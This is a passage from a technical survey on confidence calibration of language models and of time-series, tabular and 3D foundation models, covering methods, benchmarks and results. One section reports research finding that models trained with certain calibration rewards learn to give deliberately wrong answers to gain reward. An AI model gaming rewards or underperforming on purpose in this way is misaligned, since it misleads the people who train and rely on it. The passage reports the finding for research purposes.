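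Other results also cast doubt on very local temperatures. Shen and colleagues found that a separate temperature for each question worked slightly worse than the task's average temperature. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) applied per-token temperatures to a different problem, matching a small model's probabilities to those of a larger one. The best temperatures chosen with hindsight would have helped a lot, but predictors trained to choose them did no better than one global temperature.

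### The base model's confidence as a target

Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so their confidence can be used in place of missing labels. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried choosing the temperature that brings each post-trained model's probabilities closest to its base model's on unlabelled questions. This made the models underconfident.

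Choosing a temperature $T$ that matches the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's causes problems on questions where the two models disagree. The base model's confidence describes the accuracy of its own answer and provides little information about a different answer from the post-trained model. Suppose the post-trained model has logits of 0, 3, 0 and 0 for options A to D, so it chooses B with a confidence of 0.87. If the base model gives 0.7 to B and 0.1 to each other option, the best temperature is 1.54, which lowers the confidence in B to 0.70. If the base model instead gives 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B, no finite temperature is best, because the match keeps improving as $T$ rises and all four probabilities approach 0.25.

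If a fifth of the questions are of the second kind and the rest are of the first, the best shared temperature is 2.1. This temperature gives a confidence of 0.58 on every question, although the accuracy estimated from the base model's figures is 70% where the models agree.

In general, the best temperature for a question is infinite when the average of the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their unweighted average. Luo and colleagues state a looser condition, that the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. With more than two options, this doesn't guarantee that the best temperature is infinite, because the base model may favour an answer that the post-trained model ranks a close second.

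Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) fits the temperature only on questions where the pre-trained and post-trained models choose the same answer, so they are either both right or both wrong. The table gives average ECE over the MMLU subjects.

| Model | Uncalibrated | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
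| Yi-1.5 (34B) | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels, but temperature scaling had only MMLU's small validation set for each subject. With more labels, it would probably have done better than DACA.

The base model can come from a different model family. Luo and colleagues used three small base models from other families to calibrate GPT-4o, whose own base version is not public, on medical exam questions. ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, depending on the base model, and was lowest with the best calibrated one. For free text, they applied the method to P(True), which reduced the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052.

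Fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agree can introduce errors. When a much stronger model agrees with the base model, the answer is more likely to be right than the base model's confidence suggests, so the fitted temperature is too high. Questions on which the models disagree are probably harder, and the temperature may be too low for them. These errors partly offset each other but may not fully cancel. *DiCal* (2026) compares the process that produces the two models' outputs as well as the outputs themselves. With Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU, it reached an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.108 without calibration.

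### Retraining for calibration with CALM

Because the Alpaca temperatures failed, Jin and colleagues concluded that one should change the model instead. Their method, CALM, solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on labelled text after giving each token in the vocabulary its own logit multiplier and offset. The outer problem is to choose the multipliers and offsets that maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs, which makes those predictions as spread out as possible. An exact solution would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM approximates it by training a copy of the model for 20 steps at a time. A full run takes about two hours on one GPU, whereas fitting a temperature takes less than a minute.

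All four models had gone through preference training. The closest competitor was calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* introduced. CFT adds a term to the training loss that pulls the confidence in each bin towards that bin's accuracy. The table shows ECE and accuracy on the exam questions after training on Alpaca (cross-domain) or on other exam questions (in-domain).

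| Model | Original accuracy | CFT, cross-domain | CALM, cross-domain | CFT, in-domain | CALM, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 66.8% | 0.171 / 64.1% | 0.105 / 64.5% | 0.241 / 71.7% | 0.175 / 68.1% |
| Vicuna | 44.7% | 0.175 / 42.2% | 0.038 / 45.0% | 0.239 / 56.4% | 0.038 / 45.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 59.7% | 0.181 / 62.5% | 0.088 / 59.0% | 0.237 / 69.4% | 0.086 / 62.2% |
| Mistral | 59.8% | 0.204 / 49.3% | 0.082 / 51.6% | 0.245 / 67.2% | 0.253 / 60.9% |

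Across domains, CALM improved the calibration of all four models and beat the Alpaca temperature on all but OLMo. However, Mistral's accuracy fell by eight points as its cross-domain calibration improved. In-domain, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on every model.

Among the other baselines Jin and colleagues tested, label smoothing beat temperature scaling only for OLMo on in-domain data. An entropy penalty with a fixed weight gave a higher cross-domain ECE than CALM on all four models. A version that alternated between the two problems without linking them reduced Mistral's accuracy to 26%, about chance level for four options.

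The cross-domain result warrants caution. Entropy contains no information about accuracy, so nothing in the outer problem ensures that it stops lowering confidence at the right point. Jin and colleagues chose the learning rates by lowest ECE, and the values they list for the chosen settings are identical to the reported test results. This suggests that they picked the best of 12 settings on the test questions, an advantage the Alpaca temperature did not have. Results also varied between training runs. Over three runs, ECE averaged 0.110 for Llama (standard deviation 0.085) and 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121), while Vicuna and OLMo were stable.

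The comparison with CFT may also be uneven. In these experiments, the calibration term had a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary loss, so unless its values were very large, the CFT baseline was close to plain fine-tuning. Four of CALM's five creators had also worked on CFT, so the low weight is probably not due to unfamiliarity with the method. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* itself holds that fine-tuning can restore calibration without reducing performance only up to a point, and it adds an explicit penalty on ECE for models fine-tuned beyond that point.

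On free-text trivia, Jin and colleagues measured semantic confidence from 20 sampled answers to each question. Average ECE was 0.085 for the original models, 0.067 with CALM and 0.111 with the best version of CFT. With only 300 questions, chance could produce an ECE of 0.04 to 0.05, so CALM's improvement is uncertain. Mistral had an ECE of 0.335 on exam questions but only 0.074 on trivia, so repeated sampling may provide usable confidence without recalibration, though this requires generating many answers to each question.

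### Asking the model how confident it is

Users can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, even when its token probabilities are hidden. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that in models trained with human feedback, this stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities, reducing expected calibration error (ECE) by about half.

Later results were less encouraging. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated confidence in multiples of five between 80% and 100%, as people tend to do, and reported an average ECE above 0.377 for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. On MMLU, Luo and colleagues found that stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than token probabilities for Llama 3 (0.112 against 0.129), a slightly higher one for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and a much higher one for Yi-1.5 (0.272 against 0.162). Whether asking a model for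 its confidence improves calibration therefore depends on the model, and probably on the prompt.

To counter the ownership bias they found, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues present the model's answer as if the user had written it, then ask the model for its confidence. Compared with leaving the answer in the assistant's turn, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.18 when the model stated its confidence as a percentage and 0.26 when it used words. But most answers in that test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The benefit may be smaller for answers a model chose itself.

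With a few hundred labelled answers, one can also apply histogram binning to the model's stated confidence values. This needs no logits, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones with the same stated confidence.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for the confidence it states as well as for its answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that using a proper scoring rule as the only reward is dangerous because it can favor deliberately wrong answers. With the negative Brier score, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 0.6 expects a reward of −0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it receives the maximum reward, 0.

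Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive. A model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $p^2$ if it states $p$, which is always better than failing on purpose. But if the Brier penalty counts double, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 and again does better by failing. With a logarithmic penalty, the model does better by failing deliberately on sufficiently hard questions, however small the penalty's weight. Tan and colleagues found that models do game rewards in this way when trained on practical datasets, and that rewards meeting their conditions resist it.

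Reinforcement learning with a sound reward can still fail to calibrate a model that rarely gives low confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each value in proportion to how often the model produces it, so the probabilities of rare values hardly change. After such training, Qwen3 (8B) was 39 percentage points less accurate on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

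One remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). For a question with a 60% success rate, correct responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target over all 50 responses is 0.6. Each target value appears equally often in the training data. The model learns confidence from all responses but reasoning only from correct ones.

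The table gives results for RLCR, a reinforcement-learning method whose reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The general benchmarks differ from the mathematics problems used in training.

| Qwen3 (8B) | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |

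CalibSFT also lowered ECE for the other four reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested, without reducing average accuracy. But an ECE of 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, so users should check whether the stated confidence matches accuracy on their own questions.

### Requirements and uses

The choice depends mainly on what a user can access.

| Method | Labels | Access to the model | Sensible when |
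|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | At least 30 from the task, preferably a few hundred | Token probabilities | The model does one well-defined task |
| Thermometer | From about ten related tasks | Token probabilities and hidden states | New tasks of a similar kind keep arriving |
| Adaptive Temperature Scaling | General instruction data | Token probabilities and hidden states | Tasks are unpredictable and the model is open |
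| DACA | None | Token probabilities, plus those of any well-calibrated base model | Unlabelled questions are plentiful and experts are expensive |
| CALM or CFT | Training data, plus some labels to choose settings | Weights | The developer is fine-tuning the model anyway |
| Repeated sampling | None | Text output | Short answers justify the cost of many samples |
| Stated confidence | None, or a few hundred to correct it | Text output | Token probabilities are hidden |
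| CalibSFT and calibration rewards | Questions with checkable answers | Weights | The developer is training a reasoning model |

Using one temperature for a whole task can't help a user filter out errors when the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. There is better evidence for using CalibSFT with reinforcement learning for this. On the mathematics benchmarks, the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 72% for the original model and 86% after this training.

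## How calibrated are foundation models for time series, tables and 3D scenes?

Foundation models for time series and tables are often fairly well calibrated as released, while models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images are strongly overconfident. All of these models learn from large, varied datasets, so broad pretraining does not guarantee calibration. Calibration seems to depend more on whether the new data resemble the pretraining data, and perhaps on whether the model receives known outcomes from the new task before it makes predictions.

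### Calibration of intervals

Forecasting models give quantiles instead of a top-class probability, because a quantity such as tomorrow's electricity demand has no list of classes. The outcome should be at or below the 0.9-quantile 90% of the time, and a 90% interval runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile. The model is calibrated if such intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. If they contain it only 77% of the time, they are too narrow and the model is overconfident, whereas at 98% they are too wide and the model is underconfident.

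Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper from the satellite-image study of the same name), measured this in two ways. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) compares each quantile level $q$ from 0.1 to 0.9 with $c_q$, the share of outcomes at or below the predicted $q$-quantile:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{q}\,\lvert q - c_q\rvert$$

It ranges from 0 to 0.5. The centred calibration error (CCE) is a signed measure. For central intervals with nominal coverage $s$ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it is the average of $s$ minus the share of outcomes inside the interval. Like the signed calibration gap, it is positive when a model is overconfident.

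Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution, and a model predicts the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation. Its 80% intervals then contain 48% of outcomes, which gives a PCE of 0.10 and a CCE of +0.22. If the model instead predicts twice the correct standard deviation, its 80% intervals contain 99% of outcomes, which gives a PCE of 0.11 and a CCE of −0.25.

### Five time-series models and two baselines

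Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. Each reads the past values of a series and forecasts the next 64 values without training on that dataset. They compared these models with two baselines that learned from each dataset's own training period: ARIMA, a classical statistical method that predicts from recent values and recent errors, and N-BEATS, a task-specific deep network.

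| Data | PCE: foundation models | PCE: N-BEATS / ARIMA | CCE: foundation models | CCE: N-BEATS / ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 / 0.176 | −0.02 to +0.01 | −0.04 / −0.35 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 / 0.131 | −0.03 to +0.05 | −0.20 / −0.26 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 / 0.141 | −0.05 to +0.03 | −0.17 / −0.28 |
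| Heart rate, every second | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 / 0.204 | −0.06 to +0.11 | −0.24 / −0.41 |
| New York crime reports, daily | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 / 0.168 | −0.04 to +0.02 | −0.21 / −0.34 |
| US patents, monthly | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 / 0.247 | +0.03 to +0.20 | +0.32 / +0.03 |

On the first five datasets, every foundation model had a lower PCE than either baseline, and the foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. On the patent data, every model was overconfident and had a high PCE. The pretraining data for Moirai 2.0 and YingLong included the sales data, yet these two had the highest PCE of the five models on it.

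ARIMA's results probably understate how well the method can do. Adler and colleagues also tested all the models on pure noise from a normal distribution, where ARIMA's intervals should have been almost exactly right. They were about twice the correct width, with a CCE of −0.24, as in the example above. The fitting procedure or the calculation of the quantiles may have widened them. N-BEATS is the fairer baseline, although it was trained on only about 700 time steps per series.

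Earlier claims that these foundation models are well calibrated relied on scores such as the weighted quantile loss, which measures calibration and accuracy together. ARIMA had the best weighted quantile loss on the glucose data, even though its PCE was three to four times that of the foundation models.

Adler and colleagues suggest that training on a quantile loss makes the foundation models calibrated. For the 0.9-quantile, this loss penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes are at or below the forecast, so the loss rewards calibration. The loss can only be part of the explanation, because the log loss used to train image classifiers also rewards calibration, and the N-BEATS models in the comparison also learned from a quantile loss. Foundation models learn from far more data, which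 should also help by narrowing the calibration generalization gap.

### Output distributions and long forecasts

The form of a model's output can affect its calibration. Adler and colleagues froze the five pretrained networks and trained new output layers. Layers that predicted quantiles, a Student's t distribution or a mixture of distributions were about equally well calibrated, but layers that predicted a normal distribution were consistently underconfident.

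Adler and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution is not flexible enough. Real series sometimes have large jumps, and a normal distribution can fit them only by widening everywhere. For example, if outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, 89% of them fall within the 80% interval of a normal distribution with the same variance.

The models were overconfident on long forecasts. Many models predict a limited number of steps at once, then use their own forecasts as input to continue. If a model feeds back only its median forecast, the next forecast leaves out the uncertainty that has built up so far. For example, if a series moves up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1 per step, the forecast's standard deviation should be 16 after 256 steps. A model that restarts from its median every 64 steps ends with a standard deviation of 8, so its 80%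 intervals contain only 48% of outcomes.

Two methods are meant to preserve uncertainty when a model feeds its predictions back in to make a longer forecast. The first, used by Moirai 2.0, continues separately from each predicted quantile and combines the results. The second continues from values drawn at random from the predicted distribution, and repeats this 100 times to get 100 possible futures. In forecasts of 256 steps, the second method gave better calibrated intervals, but both left the models overconfident. Overconfidence was worst when models predicted only 16 or 32 steps at a time, where the CCE of the quantile method was often above 0.15. TiRex and YingLong can make long forecasts without feeding their predictions back, and they were neither clearly overconfident nor clearly underconfident.

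### What a pooled error hides

PCE can be low even when a model makes large calibration errors, if they are in opposite directions and cancel out. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, and computes calibration error at three levels of detail. The first measure pools all forecasts, as Adler and colleagues did. The second computes the error separately for each step into the future, then averages the results. The third also groups forecasts by predicted value, to check whether high and low forecasts are equally reliable. Each measure is at least as large as the one before because fewer errors can cancel out.

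| Model | Form of output | Pooled | By step | By step and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Mixture of distributions | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities of value ranges | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Probabilities of value ranges | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
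| Sundial | Sampled futures | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The pooled errors of TiRex and Chronos-Bolt are close to their averages of 0.056 and 0.058 over Adler and colleagues' six datasets. The two studies therefore differ less in the size of the pooled error than in whether they treat it as a sufficient test. The larger study has no ARIMA or N-BEATS baseline, so it provides no evidence against the finding that foundation models are better calibrated than those methods.

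A small pooled calibration error can hide large errors in subsets of the forecasts. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.008, but its coverage was off by up to 38 percentage points at particular hours of the day. On air pollution data, errors in high and low forecasts cancelled out. When the same model predicted high pollution, more than a quarter of outcomes fell below its 0.1-quantile, instead of the expected tenth. Someone who needs warnings of high pollution would therefore get less reliable forecasts than the pooled error suggests.

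Chance explains some of the increase from left to right in the table, as it does when ECE rises with more bins. Statistical tests still found real differences between steps in 82% of the testable combinations of model and dataset, and between predicted values in 65%.

The form of a model's output also seems to affect calibration. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. It was the only model in the table that generates whole future trajectories without an explicit distribution, so its result may not apply to others of that kind. Predicting quantiles does not ensure good calibration either, since TimesFM-2.5 was clearly worse calibrated than the other two quantile models.

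Post-hoc calibration of forecasts usually relabels the quantiles. If only 77% of past outcomes fell below the predicted 0.9-quantile, the method relabels that prediction as the 0.77-quantile and uses a higher value for the 0.9-quantile. On daily Seattle traffic data, isotonic regression used this way raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all models, fitting on the earliest 20% of forecasts lowered the pooled calibration error on later forecasts by 37%, but lowered the error by step by only 19%.

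A single relabelling moves coverage in the same direction at every forecast step, so it cannot fix errors that differ in direction. If 100% of outcomes fall below the 0.9-quantile one hour ahead and 80% do two hours ahead, the pooled error at that level is zero, but each forecast is off by 10 percentage points. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that no single relabelling can bring the error averaged across steps below half the amount that pooling hides.

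Changes over time also limit recalibration. When the calibration forecasts came from random dates instead of the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67%. A test that mixes past and future this way overstates how well recalibration will work on new data.

### How TabPFN makes predictions

TabPFN-TS, one of the forecasting models in the table, is an adaptation of a model for tables. TabPFN is a family of models from the company Prior Labs that predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a borrower will default. Its developers pretrain it on synthetic tables:

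1. They draw a random mechanism from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible relationships between columns.
2. They generate a table from this mechanism and hide the labels of some rows.
3. The network predicts the hidden labels from the labelled rows, and training lowers its NLL on them.
4. They repeat this for millions of tables.

TabPFN takes the labelled rows of a real table together with the new rows, and predicts the new labels in one pass without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

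The best possible prediction in this training is the Bayesian one. It averages the predictions of all mechanisms $\phi$, weighted by how probable each is given the labelled rows $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

Suppose a table has no useful columns, so the only unknown is the default rate, and the prior makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $k$ defaults among $n$ borrowers, the Bayesian prediction for the next borrower is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. With 3 defaults among 10 borrowers, that is 33%. Among all synthetic tables with 3 defaults in 10 rows, a third of the next borrowers default, so the prediction is calibrated. Developers can generate as many new tables as they like, so the network is unlikely to memorise them.

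This calibration holds on average over the prior, but real tables may not resemble it. With no defaults among 10 borrowers, the same formula gives a default probability of 8.3%, which is far too high if the bank lends only to customers with a default rate of about 1%. More labelled rows reduce the influence of the prior, and after no defaults among 1,000 borrowers, the prediction is 0.1%. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, warn that a mismatch between the prior and real credit data can harm both calibration and accuracy.

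### Calibration of TabPFN in independent tests

TabPFN's developers report that a version for data that change over time has a lower ECE than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, a later and larger study by other researchers, tests TabPFN 2.5 and eight other classifiers on the outputs of frozen encoders for images, text and audio. On tasks with ten classes, TabPFN had an average ECE of 0.031 to 0.038, depending on how many features it received, compared with 0.063 to 0.065 for logistic regression and 0.065 to 0.083 for XGBoost.

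Most of this advantage disappears after temperature scaling. The table gives averages for ten classes with 100 labelled examples each.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE before / after scaling | NLL before / after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 91.3% | 0.027 / 0.018 | 0.261 / 0.256 |
| Logistic regression | 89.7% | 0.065 / 0.020 | 0.537 / 0.319 |
| Small neural network | 90.0% | 0.054 / 0.020 | 0.422 / 0.315 |
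| XGBoost | 86.4% | 0.036 / 0.025 | 0.433 / 0.424 |
| Random forest | 87.5% | 0.256 / 0.021 | 0.704 / 0.411 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.6% | 0.034 / 0.037 | 1.530 / 1.521 |

Logistic regression had a lower ECE after scaling than TabPFN had without it. TabPFN still had the lowest NLL, partly because it was more accurate. Its practical advantage is therefore that it is well calibrated without an extra fitting step.

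TabPFN was not always better calibrated. On recordings of spoken digits, its ECE was 0.058, compared with 0.020 for logistic regression. TabPFN's ECE was also higher than its error rate of 0.042, which overconfidence alone can't cause, so it must have been underconfident on some recordings.

The same paper compares seven in-context models. All except an older version of TabPFN had a lower ECE than nearest neighbours, the best calibrated of the three conventional classifiers tested. TabDPT tied for the lowest ECE, at 0.019, and its developers pretrained it only on real tables, so synthetic data do not seem to be necessary for good calibration. The models all learned to predict hidden values from other rows in the same table.

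Baesens and colleagues compared 33 classifiers on 14 loan datasets with default rates from 6.7% to 40%. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by risk best, but it predicted slightly too few defaults in every dataset. If the direction of the error were random, it would be the same in all 14 datasets only about once in 8,000 times.

| Model | Average observed minus predicted default rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
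| TabPFN-3 | +1.42 |
| TabICLv2, another in-context model | +0.68 |
| Logistic regression | +0.08 |
| CatBoost, based on decision trees | −1.27 |

An average gap of 1.42 points is modest next to an average default rate of 22%. It wouldn't affect a bank that only ranks applicants, but a bank that sets aside money for expected losses would reserve too little. A mismatch with the prior could explain the gap, though Baesens and colleagues did not test this. Logistic regression has an advantage in this comparison because standard fitting makes its average prediction equal to the default rate in the training data. An accurate average doesn't show that its predictions for individual borrowers are calibrated.

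### Overconfidence in 3D reconstruction

3D reconstruction models take several images of a scene and predict the position of the surface visible at each pixel, along with a confidence for each position. This confidence is not a probability. Its meaning comes from the training loss,

$$L = \sum_i \bigl(C_i e_i - \alpha \log C_i\bigr),$$

where $e_i$ is the error at pixel $i$, $C_i$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term makes confidence costly where the error is large, and the second rewards confidence everywhere. For pixels with the same confidence, the loss is lowest when $C$ equals $\alpha$ divided by their average error. A user can therefore read $\alpha/C$ as the expected error. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a confidence of 4 implies an expected error of 0.05. The model is calibrated if the actual error is on average equal to the expected one.

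In *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 13 datasets. In the median case, the predicted uncertainty was off by a factor of 2.4. The table gives medians over the datasets for the ratio of actual to expected error in the least and most confident pixels, and for the coverage of 90% intervals.

| Model | Error ratio, least confident | Error ratio, most confident | Coverage of 90% intervals |
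|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.26 | 3.22 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 1.67 | 3.19 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 2.14 | 15.24 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 1.99 | 7.62 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 2.31 | 6.08 | 40% |

The models' overconfidence was greatest where their confidence was highest. Their confidence still ranked pixels within an image fairly well by error, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 between predicted uncertainty and error. But many reconstruction programs keep every point above a fixed confidence threshold, which works only if the same confidence corresponds to the same error in every scene.

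The other two models are StreamVGGT and VGGT. StreamVGGT learned to imitate another model, and its uncertainty was close to calibrated when Deng and colleagues measured errors against that model's output. It too was overconfident when they measured errors against the true positions. Outsiders cannot calculate VGGT's expected errors because the value of $\alpha$ is not public, but they can still compare them between pixels because $\alpha$ multiplies them all equally. VGGT's errors shrank too slowly as its confidence rose, as in the five models above.

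Deng and colleagues trained a confidence layer to the optimum of its loss on the training scenes, and it was still overconfident on new scenes, so incomplete training does not explain the overconfidence. They attribute it to differences between training and use in the data, how errors are measured or how the model's output is scaled. The result resembles the calibration generalization gap in image classifiers.

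Multiplying every predicted uncertainty by one constant would correct the average but not the extra overconfidence of the most confident pixels. Deng and colleagues therefore used two constants:

$$\text{corrected uncertainty} = a\left(\frac{\alpha}{C}\right)^{b}$$

An exponent $b$ below 1 reduces the differences in uncertainty between pixels. With $b = 0.65$, doubling the original uncertainty raises the corrected one by only 57%. When the constants came from other datasets, the correction reduced the median factor from 2.4 to 1.35. It worked less well for individual scenes, and coverage was still off by more than five percentage points in two thirds of the held-out scenes.

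### Pretraining as a source of calibration

The training loss alone can't explain why the 3D models did so much worse, because the quantile loss, TabPFN's log loss and the 3D loss are all lowest when the model's uncertainty is right on average over the training data. The 3D result therefore weakens Adler and colleagues' suggestion that a calibration-aware loss is what protects forecasting models from overconfidence.

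Similarity to the pretraining data better explains how calibrated these models are. TabPFN's calibration is guaranteed at best for tables like those its prior generates, and the 3D confidence layer was calibrated only on its training scenes. Similarly, the satellite-image encoders became badly overconfident under simulated cloud. A mismatch with the pretraining data may also explain why all the forecasting models failed on the patent data, though nobody has measured how much the two differ.

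The models also differ in what information they get about a new task. A forecasting model receives the past values of the series and TabPFN receives labelled rows from the table it has to complete, so both can estimate how predictable the outcome is. A 3D model receives images but no true positions, so it has no direct evidence of how large its errors are in a new scene. This could explain why calibration carries over better to new series and tables than to new scenes, but none of these studies tested it. One could test it by giving a 3D model a few measured distances in each new scene and checking whether its calibration improves.
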